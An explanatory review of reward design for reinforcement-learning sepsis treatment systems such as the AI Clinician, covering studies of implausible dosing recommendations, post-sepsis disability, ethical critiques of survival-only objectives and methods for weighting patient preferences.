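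Starting vasopressin early may also be harmful. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, developed in nine of 19 patients (47.4%) who received vasopressin before norepinephrine had reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, compared with five of 38 (13.2%) who passed that dose without receiving vasopressin. The groups were small, came from a single hospital, and may have differed in other ways. A mortality-only reward would count this harm only if it led to death.

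### High doses in simulated patients

A survival reward can produce aggressive recommendations without any good evidence that they help. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. They looked for states where the policy recommended much more treatment than clinicians usually gave, used the model to simulate what would happen next, and compared the simulations with patients' medical notes.

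One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had reduced or stopped her fluid and vasopressor, and later gave diuretics to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting both, with 848 ml of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor over four hours. For patients in her state, clinicians most often gave 30 ml and no vasopressor.

The reason was probably a small sample. Clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment only six times in that state, just above the AI Clinician's minimum of five, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The learner does not account for this uncertainty and ranks six survivors out of six above 148 out of 161.

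To see how common the problem was, the team examined the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment least often. On average, the data contained 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment per state and 154.5 of the usual treatment. Usual care involved no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87, with a large dose in 49. These states accounted for 26.2% of transitions in the training data.

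Random choice could produce nearly the same numbers. Excluding no vasopressor with the usual amount of fluid leaves 24 treatments, of which 20 include a vasopressor and ten include a large dose. A learner that picked among them at random would recommend a vasopressor in about 83 of the 100 states and a large dose in about 42. The comparison is rough, because the minimum of five examples rules out some treatments in each state, but it suggests that the learner may not have systematically favored high doses. When usual care includes no vasopressor, most alternatives to it include one. Ji and colleagues said only that the high doses "may be linked" to small samples.

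They also found that the model's simulated patients often left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which a doctor would normally avoid. In the training data, 4.9% of courses that ended in discharge and survival had a vasopressor in the last step, compared with 52.8% in the simulated courses. This is partly because the AI Clinician's code cuts off long records and assigns the final reward at that point, as though the patient had just been discharged. A patient who is on a high dose at the cut-off and later recovers therefore appears to have gone straight from that dose to survival.

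This cut-off also made the model predict that stays would end too early. Ji and colleagues found many more very short courses in the simulations than in the real data, although the developers had shown that the average lengths were nearly the same.

Not every implausible case involved too much treatment. For a man with advanced lung cancer, the policy recommended little fluid or vasopressor, and he was alive at day 90 in every simulated course. In reality, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care 12 days after his record ended, and he died soon after.

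### Vasopressors in the last hours of life

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that a learned policy differed most clearly from clinicians when patients were near death. They trained neural networks on hourly MIMIC-III records, using Raghu and colleagues' reward without its lactate term.

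The networks consistently recommended vasopressors for patients who were about to die, and did so more often as death approached. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. The networks' recommendations were similar for patients held back from training, when the team used a different learning algorithm, and when it required several networks to agree before recommending the drug. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

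The team did not conclude that the clinicians had been wrong. They explained that the rewards did not reflect families' decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment after talking with the doctors. Such decisions were common but missing from the training data. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they suggest that patients in these high-risk states could benefit from more frequent vasopressors, and they call for clinical verification.

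Comfort care could well account for much of the fall in the last ten hours, since most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit treatment. It could also have influenced the networks, because a network trained on data that omit why clinicians stopped a vasopressor will tend to recommend continuing it. Unrecorded comfort care may therefore have widened the gap both by lowering the treatment clinicians gave and by raising the treatment the networks recommended.

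Comfort care probably does not explain the whole difference, because clinicians were giving vasopressors less often than the networks recommended even before the final ten hours. The networks recommended fluid for dying patients about as often as clinicians gave it, although comfort care might be expected to end fluid treatment too. The fluid comparison is hard to interpret because the small volumes used to deliver pain medicine may count as fluid.

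Researchers could test this explanation using MIMIC-III's code status entries, which exist for some patients. If the fall disappeared among patients with no recorded limit on treatment, comfort care would be the likely cause. If it remained, other possible causes would include unrecorded limits or doctors judging that the drug had stopped working. Until someone does this test, the finding shows that the policy would treat dying patients more intensively than their clinicians did, but not how many of those patients would have wanted the extra treatment or survived because of it.

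### Why a survival reward can err in either direction

The concern about aggressive care is justified in that a mortality-only reward does not penalize treatment. Suppose a dying patient has a 1% chance of survival without a vasopressor and a 1.5% chance with one. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring the discount, the expected rewards are −98 and −97, so the learner recommends the drug, however unpleasant the treatment is.

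But if the estimated chance with the drug were 0.5%, the value would be −99 and the learner would recommend against it just as strongly. The reward does not depend on the dose, so the learner recommends whichever treatment has the higher estimated survival, even by a tiny margin. Several kinds of error can determine which treatment that is.

| What happens in the data | How it looks to the learner | Likely effect on the policy |
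|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients receive more of the drug | The drug appears harmful | Less treatment |
| Staff stop the drug for comfort care and the patient dies | Stopping appears deadly | More treatment |
| Researchers exclude patients who died soon after the drug was stopped | Stopping appears safe | Less treatment |
| A few patients happen to survive after a rare dose | The rare dose appears best | More treatment where usual care is light, less where it is heavy |

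Jeter and colleagues described a case of too little treatment, in which their system left a patient's low blood pressure untreated for much of hours 20 to 35. Everyone in their training data had received both drugs, so the system had not simply copied the care of people who never needed either. Jeter and colleagues blamed how the model represented patients and the method of scoring policies. Confounding by indication is another possible cause, and would be consistent with the bias against treatment that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021.

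One such patient is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician, as Komorowski and colleagues replied. They added that knowing when not to give a drug is among the hardest things to learn in medicine. Jeter's team and Ji's team both followed the AI Clinician's method and rewarded 90-day survival, but they found opposite errors. Jeter's policy left a patient with low blood pressure untreated, while Ji's recommended restarting both drugs for a patient who was recovering well. The reward alone cannot explain this difference. The choice of patients, the length of the time step and the number of examples behind each estimate matter at least as much.

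### Medical dead ends

Researchers can also use survival rewards to find treatments to avoid because they lead to dead ends, where no later treatment can save the patient. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* argues that hospital records are too limited to identify the best treatment but may be enough to identify dangerous ones. It also raises the concern that doctors trying to ensure survival sometimes overtreat.

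Their method trains two networks. One receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the other receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the exact best action value under the first reward, then −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the lowest possible probability of death after giving treatment *a*, assuming the best care from then on. In a dead end, *Q* is −1 for every treatment. The team then limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

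π(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

The networks' estimates are uncertain, so the team used much looser thresholds. They raised a red flag when the first network's value reached −0.25, an estimated 25% risk of death, and the second's reached 0.75. A red flag therefore marks a high-risk patient, who may still recover. Among patients who died, 13.9% had a red flag throughout their last eight recorded hours, and 5% throughout their last 24. At 24 hours before death, the method classed more than 12% of the treatments given to these patients as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

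Doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply four to eight hours before the first flag. The team took this as a sign that treatment might have helped push some patients into a dead end, noting that survivors and non-survivors had looked similar until then. Clinicians may equally have raised the doses because they noticed a deterioration before it appeared in the records. The team's definition of death also covers patients who asked for treatment to stop, so some of the apparent dead ends may reflect withdrawal of treatment. The team warned against denying a patient treatment based on the flags alone.

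In a true dead end, a survival reward does not favor any treatment over another. The limit above is zero for all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, including giving neither, so no policy can satisfy it. If the learner still recommends a particular dose, the preference comes from estimation errors or another part of the reward.

The AI Clinician discounts future rewards, so a later death carries a slightly smaller penalty. This difference rarely decides the dose when survival is possible, but it is all that separates the treatments when death is certain, and the learned policy will then select whichever keeps the patient alive longest within the record. Without a discount, dying after another day on norepinephrine has exactly the same value as dying that evening under comfort care, although the difference may matter a great deal to the patient and the family.

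## What a survival reward cannot register

A mortality-only reward is the same for every patient who survives. In the AI Clinician, the learner receives 100 points whether a woman recovers fully and returns to work or leaves hospital unable to dress herself or follow a conversation.

### Equal survival, equal value

Without a discount, the value of a treatment is 200*p* − 100, where *p* is the patient's chance of survival. Disability, pain and length of stay do not appear in the formula. Two treatments with the same chance of survival have the same value, even if one leaves most survivors disabled. A treatment with a slightly better chance of survival has a higher value, whatever it does to the patient's later life. The AI Clinician's discount barely changes this because it covers at most 72 hours. A week in hospital can therefore score the same as three months.

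A broader score shows what the formula assumes about disability. Suppose a patient gives 1 point to survival in good health, 0 to death, and *u* to survival with a lasting disability. If a fraction *d* of survivors have the disability, the expected score of a treatment is

*p*(1 − *d*) + *pdu* = *p*[1 − *d*(1 − *u*)].

When *u* is 1, the score equals *p* and ranks treatments exactly as the survival reward does. Using a survival reward therefore amounts to assuming that every patient values life with a disability as highly as life in good health.

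The next table applies the score to two invented treatments. After treatment A, 80% of patients survive and 30% of the survivors have the disability. After treatment B, 78% survive and 10% of the survivors have it. The scores are out of 100.

| Value of life with the disability (*u*) | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.8 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 68.0 | 74.1 |
| −0.5 | 44.0 | 66.3 |

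Treatment A is better only for patients whose *u* is above about 0.88. The last row describes someone who considers the disability worse than death. A survival reward cannot represent that view, because it gives every survivor the maximum reward.

The disability rate among survivors would be a poor measure on its own. Suppose a treatment saves five patients who would otherwise have died, and all five live with a disability. The rate rises, even though the treatment harmed nobody who would have lived anyway. The score above handles this case correctly because each of the five adds to the total as long as *u* is positive.

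### Life after sepsis

The omission matters because many sepsis survivors have lasting impairments. Iwashyna and colleagues showed this in 2010 with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that followed older Americans for nine years. They compared the same people before and after sepsis and allowed for any decline that was already under way. According to the review *Post-sepsis syndrome*, the share of survivors with moderate to severe cognitive impairment rose by 10.6 percentage points, and survivors' cognition kept worsening for at least eight years. Hospital stays for other reasons had no such effect.

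*Improving Outcomes in Survivors of Sepsis* reports that among the study's 1,194 patients, the odds of this impairment were 3.34 times as high after sepsis (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 7.25). Together, the two results imply a rise from roughly 5% of survivors to 16%. The wide interval leaves the size of the increase uncertain, but the study compared patients with their own earlier abilities, which makes it stronger evidence than a study that first assesses patients in intensive care.

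Physical dependence is common too. *Functional dependence following intensive care unit-treated sepsis* (2024) followed 753 survivors from five German intensive-care units for three years. Their median age was 65, and three quarters had had septic shock. The team classed people as dependent if they had difficulty with at least one basic daily activity, said they needed nursing care, or had an official care level. At three years, the estimated probability of still being dependent was about 25%. About 30% had regained their independence, and 45% had died. A reward based on survival to intensive-care discharge would count all 753 as complete successes. The study followed fewer than half of the units' 1,968 intensive-care survivors, so its percentages may not hold for the rest.

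More recent work finds the same burden soon after discharge. *Association between risk factors and 1-year mortality of physical and/or cognitive components* (2026) examined the records of 210 sepsis patients who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. One month after they left the unit, 96 had a physical impairment and 59 had a cognitive one. Ninety-nine had at least one, so 56 must have had both. Forty-three patients died within a year.

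Survivors' prospects also depend on the infection they had. *Long-term outcomes after intensive care unit-treated COVID-19, influenza and respiratory sepsis* (2025) compared 12,854 people who survived intensive care in Germany in 2020. Over the following year, survivors of respiratory sepsis were 1.77 times as likely to die as survivors of sepsis from Covid-19, and 1.37 times as likely as survivors of sepsis from influenza. They also returned to hospital more often, and more of them had impairments in several areas.

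Estimates of cognitive impairment depend on how it is measured. *Cognitive Health and Quality of Life After Surviving Sepsis*, a 2025 review, cites one German study in which 57.9% of intensive-care survivors reported a new cognitive impairment, and another in which 18.5% of survivors at risk had a new cognitive diagnosis in their insurance claims. Insurance claims omit some people whose difficulties were never diagnosed, and self-reports include some who would do well on a formal test.

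These studies establish how survivors live, but they do not show that a different dose of fluid or vasopressor would have spared them disability. This matters for a dosing system because, if two doses lead to the same amount of disability, leaving disability out of the reward cannot change which one is better. Gottesman and colleagues write that each treatment decision in sepsis affects both a patient's survival and their quality of life after recovery. This is plausible for vasopressors, because the brain and kidneys need adequate blood pressure. However, *Improving Outcomes in Survivors of Sepsis* lists blood sugar control, less sedation and early movement as the ways to protect cognition. A survival reward would therefore be a more obvious mistake in a system that recommended sedatives.

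### The ethical criticism

Patients disagree about whether the treatment with the higher chance of survival is always best, but a mortality-only reward always ranks it first. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe two invented cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who each have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give them six more months, with a great deal of suffering. Sal wants to be there when her daughter gives birth in six months. Hal has settled his affairs and has no similar event to wait for. Chemotherapy plausibly benefits Sal and makes Hal worse off, but a reward for longer survival would rank it first for both.

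The ethicist Rosalind McDougall made this criticism in 2019 about IBM's Watson for Oncology, software that ranked cancer treatments with the aim of prolonging life. Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, quotes her two objections. The values behind the ranking are not those of the individual patient, and the software does not encourage doctors and patients to notice that the ranking involves values, so they may think the computer has found the right answer. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (2023) extends the criticism to most algorithms that recommend treatment, on the grounds that they maximise life expectancy while a patient may prefer the least painful treatment.

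Di Nucci replied that Watson is machine learning rather than AI, and that treating it as AI exaggerates the threat. The distinction doesn't affect this problem, because a survival reward sets the same goal whichever term is used. His other replies are stronger, including his argument that machine learning could take account of patients' varied values better than overworked oncologists do. That may be true of a system built to do this, but the AI Clinician has no variable for what a patient wants.

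He also distinguished advice from decisions, arguing that software can supply evidence and the doctor and patient then decide together. If ranked options put pressure on patients, he added, doctors have long done the same. The distinction is sound, but a recommendation adds a judgement to the evidence. If an estimated 80% of patients survive with one dose and 84% with another, advice to give the second dose includes the judgement that survival should decide the matter.

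Di Nucci's final worry was that including patients' values in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This would be a drawback, because a doctor who saw only the recommended dose could not tell how much of it came from physiology and how much from assumptions about the patient. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she saw opportunities for shared decision-making in these systems as well as risks.

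In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) proposed testing the dispute by measuring value-congruence, a concept from research on patient decision aids, to estimate the software's effect on autonomy. In a trial, researchers could record what matters to each patient and then check whether the treatment matches it more or less often when doctors use the software.

#### Who writes about sepsis systems

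McDougall, Di Nucci, and Debrabander and Mertes all write about Watson, while Muralidharan and colleagues write about medical AI in general. Their examples concern cancer treatment, which a patient can often discuss over several days. In intensive care, clinicians may change a vasopressor dose several times a day, often while the patient is sedated, so shared decisions there have to be mainly about the aims and limits of treatment.

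In *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021) point out that a board game has one goal, winning, whereas cancer treatment has several, including longer survival, less toxicity and better quality of life. These goals can conflict, as when a full dose of chemotherapy shrinks the tumour more but also does more damage. In intensive care, Roggeveen and colleagues describe the reward function as representing the goals of treatment, and note that developers typically use a single reward function. Developers who use a mortality-only reward therefore make survival the only goal for every patient before the system is used.

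Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, mainly discuss who is morally accountable if the AI Clinician's advice harms a patient. Philosophers commonly hold that people are responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. A doctor who follows the AI Clinician makes the final choice, but cannot be sure that the software's conclusions reflect the doctor's own intentions. Habli and colleagues' examples concern data, such as fluid loss that the electronic record does not capture, but the argument also applies to goals.

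In 2019, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Anthony Celi and their colleagues defended 90-day survival as what matters to patients. Komorowski and Celi, two of the AI Clinician's developers, have since criticised the assumption behind rewards like theirs. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of life, especially in patients who are frail or have advanced disease, and that it is wrong to treat every such death as a failure. They draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued in 1976 that modern medicine had turned death into a failure of treatment and so encouraged futile care.

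The two positions are partly compatible. The 2019 defence compared survival with blood pressure and other short-term measurements, while the 2026 paper compares it with comfort, dignity and quality of life. It does not mention the AI Clinician, but its criticism of data in which death counts as failure applies directly to a reward of −100 for every death.

The 2026 paper also warns that historical data rest on the assumption that sepsis is reversible, and so bias models towards escalation. Other biases are possible, and confounding by indication pushes a model the other way. Komorowski and colleagues propose that AI should help identify patients whose sepsis is probably terminal, so that clinicians talk with them and their families earlier. Withdrawn treatment would complicate these predictions in the same way as it complicates the search for dead ends. The paper acknowledges the danger of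 a self-fulfilling prophecy, but raises the possibility that in some of these cases clinicians correctly recognised that the patient was dying.

### The case for survival as the objective

Survival is easier to measure than later health. Researchers seldom disagree about whether someone has died, though they sometimes lack the date of a death outside hospital. Estimates of cognitive impairment can differ threefold between studies, and intensive-care databases rarely include later tests of memory or independence. A learner trained on a poor measure of disability might make worse recommendations than one that ignores disability.

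Patients must survive to achieve most of their other goals, such as meeting a grandchild or regaining independence. Survival also leaves them able to refuse further treatment later. These are strong reasons to aim for survival in the first hours of sepsis, when staff may know little about what the patient wants. They are much weaker for someone who has thought about the matter and refused intensive care, or whose main wish is to die at home.

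Komorowski and colleagues argued in 2019 that short-term measurements can mislead. This is also a reason to reward survival rather than blood pressure or urine output, which matter only because of what they lead to, but it is not a reason to leave out pain or independence, which patients care about for their own sake.

Another argument for a survival reward is fairness, since it gives every life saved the same credit. If developers instead set *u* at 0.5 for a disability and applied it to everyone, the learner would count saving a person who already had that disability as half a success. Many disabled people would rightly object. A survival reward can still be unfair to a patient who would refuse a particular outcome.

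Better survival and less disability may also go together. Researchers have linked physical and cognitive impairments after critical illness to higher long-term mortality, so a treatment that prevents lasting organ damage could improve both. Survival is a reasonable objective when the patient wants full treatment and the doses being compared have no known difference in their effect on disability. But the AI Clinician applies the same objective when neither condition holds.

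Defenders can reply that this does no harm as long as clinicians and families still make the decisions. The developers described their system as a way to support fellow clinicians and to "narrow down the range of possible actions". Habli and colleagues doubt that leaving the final decision to humans is enough. In their view, clinicians must either take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly.

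### Twenty-four clinicians and the AI Clinician's advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the AI Clinician on data from 18,143 MIMIC-IV patients and observed how 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system responded to its recommendations. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the fluid and vasopressor doses for four real patients from the database.

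The first patient came without a recommendation. The second came with a recommendation in words, the third added a chart of the measurements that best explained how the model had classified the patient, and the fourth replaced the chart with a ranking of five possible treatments. The team deliberately picked moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done for similar patients. Clinicians' behaviour over the three decisions with advice fell into four patterns:

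| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | It never changed a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | They often accepted one part and rejected or delayed another |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | They followed it in 3 decisions and relied on their own judgement in the rest |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

The doctors who negotiated had good clinical reasons for changing the advice. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they agreed with the recommendation for either fluid or the vasopressor, but not both. One doctor accepted a small dose of norepinephrine in principle but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Others rejected a recommended volume of fluid because of the patient's kidneys or age. Half of this group's decisions showed no influence from the advice.

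The 24 clinicians chose treatments that fully matched the recommendation about 42% of the time when they could see it, and 33% when they could not. The charts made the advice seem more useful, and the chart of measurements also raised confidence more than words alone did. Neither chart noticeably changed how often clinicians agreed with the model.

These results support the claim that clinicians still decide the dose. They also suggest that Habli and colleagues' dilemma is too stark, because many clinicians treated the advice as one piece of evidence among others. But the study was small, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and a tired doctor at night might be less inclined to weigh the advice this way.

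The study does not test whether clinicians would correct the goal. The written descriptions gave only a general context, such as sepsis from a urinary tract infection, and the data did not include what the patient would accept. No patients or relatives took part. Clinicians could use the figures they were given to object that a patient was young and short of fluid, but they had no basis for objecting that she would not want to survive on dialysis.

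Clinicians were also more open to advice when they were unsure. One who would have tried fluid agreed to a vasopressor and described the choice as "a coin toss anyway". Another, who felt ambivalent about a patient, decided to follow the software's recommendation. A patient's priorities could reasonably settle the choice between two treatments that look equally good medically, but in these cases an estimate of survival settled it. The harm from any one decision may be small, but the same reward would influence every close decision in every hospital that used the system.

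### Whether a dose reveals its goal

A recommended dose gives a clinician little indication of the goal behind it, and a clinician who does not know the goal cannot question it. Suppose the software recommends a moderate dose of norepinephrine for a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg. A system that maximised survival might recommend that dose, but so might one that rewarded a pressure above 65 or one that copied common practice. A recommendation of no fluid and no vasopressor is equally ambiguous, because it may mean that the patient is recovering or that neither treatment is likely to help. The AI Clinician has no separate option for comfort care.

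The charts in Sivaraman and colleagues' study did not show the goal either. The chart of measurements showed only why the model had assigned a patient to one of its 750 states. One doctor had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The chart instead showed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, which surprised the doctor and took extra mental effort to make sense of.

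The ranking of five treatments displayed the model's score for each. One doctor asked whether a higher score meant that patients "had better outcomes", and decided to follow the score. It estimated only survival, so the doctor could not tell from it whether the treatment also left more patients dependent.

The team had told participants that the software chose doses to "optimize mortality". Stating the goal openly helps, but it does not show whether a recommendation suits a particular patient. Muralidharan and colleagues illustrate this with another invented patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live six months to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which count each year of life according to the patient's health, recommends palliative care. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth, in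 which case the advice suits her, or that she would live those six months in severe discomfort, which she might be willing to bear. Her doctor cannot tell which, and so has no sound basis for following or ignoring the advice.

The AI Clinician might recommend a low dose of vasopressor for a patient whose main wish is to avoid long-term dialysis. That dose might protect her kidneys or put them at risk. To judge which is more likely, her doctor would need an estimate of the chance of dialysis under each dose. The AI Clinician can provide only estimates derived from survival, because its developers gave it no other outcome to predict.

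## Rewards that include quality of life and patient preferences

Suppose a seriously ill patient can have one of two treatments. Treatment A gives her a 60% chance of survival, but she would probably live with severe disability, at a quality of life of 0.4 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Treatment B gives her a 45% chance of survival at a quality of life of 0.75. A is better if the reward counts only survival, but if the reward multiplies the chance of survival by quality of life, B scores 0.34 and A scores 0.24.

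A reward can also lie between these two extremes. If *p* is the chance of survival, *q* is the quality of life afterwards, and *w* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much quality counts, then

reward = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wpq*.

When *w* is 0, the reward depends only on mortality. Treatment A scores 0.60 − 0.36*w* and treatment B scores 0.45 − 0.1125*w*, so the choice switches from A to B when *w* passes about 0.61. With the same medical evidence, a developer who sets *w* at 0.5 recommends A to everyone in this position, while one who sets it at 0.7 recommends B.

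The quality ratings affect the choice of treatment as much as *w* does. If life after treatment A rates 0.5 instead of 0.4, the better treatment changes at *w* = 0.80. If it rates above 0.56, A is better for any value of *w*.

Researchers have usually set such numbers themselves. Eckardt and colleagues found that cancer studies commonly reward tumour shrinkage and penalise toxicity, and that most test their methods on simulated patients. *Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables* (Zhong, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes a simulated trial that subtracted 60 points for a death, added 15 if the tumour disappeared, and added or subtracted 5 for changes in tumour size or wellness. The penalty for one death therefore equalled the penalty for twelve deteriorations, and patients did not help set that ratio.

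### Estimating the weight from a questionnaire

Few patients could state their own *w*. In the lecture notes *Precision Medicine*, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) write that patients would need special training to choose such a number. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, estimate it from simpler questions. Their method covers one decision between two treatments with two outcomes, *Y* and *Z*, such as relief of symptoms and freedom from side effects. It has four steps:

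1. Use past patients to predict *Y* and *Z* under each treatment from a patient's characteristics and questionnaire answers.
2. Assume that each patient has a hidden preference *h*, and that the log-odds of answering yes to question *j* are β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼ*h*. Estimate the β values from everyone's answers.
3. Find the *h* that best fits the new patient's answers, and convert it into a weight between 0 and 1 with the function Φ(*h*), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *h*.
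4. Recommend the treatment with the higher value of Φ(*h*)*Y* + [1 − Φ(*h*)]*Z*.

An *h* of 0 gives equal weights, and an *h* of 0.27 gives a weight of about 0.61. If Φ(*h*) replaced *w* in the opening example, patients with an *h* above 0.27 would receive treatment B.

Butler and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, a randomised trial of schizophrenia drugs, comparing four newer drugs as a group with an older one, perphenazine. They used patients' answers to nine of ten yes-or-no questions about their attitudes to medication. The newer drugs tended to do better on symptoms and perphenazine on side effects. A rule that took preferences into account fell between the rules that considered only symptoms or only side effects. This shows that the method can be applied to real patients' answers, but nobody tested whether patients treated by the rule were happier with their results.

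Answers to the questionnaire can show that one patient minds side effects more than another, but not how many side effects either would accept for a given relief of symptoms. To set this trade-off, the model assumes a distribution of *h* among patients. If that distribution is centred on zero, half the patients get a weight above 0.5, whatever the questions were.

### Several decisions and several outcomes

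Zhong and colleagues extended the approach to two successive treatments and to the choice between a longer life and a better one. Their method, Survival Augmented Patient Preference Q-learning, gives each stage the reward

(1 − *w*)*S* + *wqS*,

where *S* is the time survived in that stage. This is the formula from the opening example with survival time in place of the chance of survival. Patients answer yes-or-no questions at each stage, and the latest answers replace the earlier ones. The learner first works out the best second treatment for each patient, then chooses the first treatment on the assumption that the best second one will follow. Some patients drop out before their survival time is known, so the method gives more weight to patients with complete records who resemble them.

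The team tested the method only on simulated patients, 500 or 1,000 at a time. For about half of them, one option for the second treatment offered more time and another offered better quality. When the choice of second treatment mattered to most patients, the method picked the right treatment at both stages for over 78% of them. When the choice hardly mattered to three quarters of them, it did so for 61% to 65%. Guessing would be right at both stages for 25%. The simulated answers followed the model that the method assumes, but real answers may not. The method also assumes that nobody dies during the first stage, which is reasonable for chronic kidney disease, the team's main example, but not for the first hours of septic shock.

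Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) allow any fixed number of decisions and outcomes in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Each patient has a hidden set of weights that add up to 1, and the learner maximises the weighted sum of the outcomes. The team modelled its main simulations on BEST, a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain in which the outcomes are pain, enjoyment of life and general activity. Patients in BEST choose between two described situations in each of 12 questions, rank the three outcomes, and rate their satisfaction with their latest treatment from 1 to 7. The satisfaction rating helps with the gap in the questionnaire method by connecting a patient's weights to results the patient has experienced.

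The calculation separates what patients want from what treatments do:

E[utility | history, treatment] = E[weights | history] · E[outcomes | history, treatment]

The dot means multiplying each weight by its own outcome and adding the results. Researchers can then estimate the two parts separately, but this is valid only if the recorded history captures every way in which preferences influence treatment and outcomes. The assumption would fail, for example, if a patient told her doctor that she dreaded dialysis but never answered a question about it.

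In simulations with 600 patients, roughly the trial's planned size, the learned policy improved on the observed treatments by 0.177 points of utility. A policy that gave all three outcomes equal weight gained 0.171, and one given every patient's true weights gained 0.190. These differences are small compared with the variation between simulation runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.12. A policy that maximised only the final satisfaction rating gained 0.116 with 600 patients, but with 4,800 it had the largest gain of any policy, at 0.341. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from predicting outcomes well, and knowing individual preferences added little. Preferences would matter more where treatments differ as sharply as A and B do.

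Zitovsky and colleagues also propose two policies for patients whose weights remain uncertain. Suppose a patient's answers show only that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. Treatment A is better at the average value, 0.55, and at 61% of the possible values, so a policy based on either criterion would choose A. A more cautious policy compares each treatment's worst score within the range. Both score worst at *w* = 0.8, where A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.36, so this policy chooses B. Someone therefore has to decide how cautious the policy should be, because the same answers can lead to either treatment.

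### When patients and clinicians disagree

Patients and clinicians may weigh the same outcomes differently. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which both groups compared six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. After the risk of liver damage, patients cared most about how and how often they would take the drug, while clinicians ranked those two features last.

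PiPrO combines the two perspectives in one prediction. Templin and colleagues used a language model to describe each of 10,000 invented cases twice, from the community's point of view and from a physician's. A small neural network predicts an outcome from each description, such as whether a patient will take a medicine as prescribed. PiPrO blends the two predictions using a weight, α, that ranges from 0 (physician only) to 1 (community only). It learns α from simulated feedback. The community feedback covered every case but contained random errors, while the simulated physicians commented on only some cases and leaned towards predicting that patients would take their medicine.

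As the team made community feedback less accurate, the learned weight α moved towards the physicians, and as they made physicians more biased, it moved towards the community. When both sources were degraded, α settled near 0.5. However, the learned weight was often a poor choice for accuracy, because predictions were best with α between about 0.4 and 0.6 and the program moved α close to 0 or 1 when only one source was unreliable.

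PiPrO does not choose treatments, and it resolves a different kind of disagreement from the one over A and B. Each simulated case had one correct answer, so α mainly reflected which group was right more often. A patient who prefers B and a doctor who prefers A may agree on every medical fact, in which case knowing more about who is reliable cannot resolve their disagreement.

Another method infers preferences from what clinicians do. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* assumes that clinicians try to do what is best for each patient and sometimes fail. As Kosorok and colleagues explain, the program tries many weights, works out the best treatment for each patient under each one, and keeps the weight that best explains the clinicians' choices. Patients do not have to answer questions, which would be convenient in intensive care. But clinicians' choices there also depend on local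 custom, and this method could mistake differences in custom for differences in what patients want.

### Keeping the outcomes separate

Researchers can also avoid choosing a weight in advance. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program can estimate a separate action value for each outcome and discard only the treatments that another treatment beats on every outcome. The patient and doctor then choose from the remaining treatments. The next table adds a third treatment, C, to the opening example.

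| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Quality of life | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Survival × quality | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Reward with *w* at 0.5 | 0.420 | 0.394 | 0.400 |
| Reward with *w* at 0.61 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| Reward with *w* at 0.7 | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.360 |

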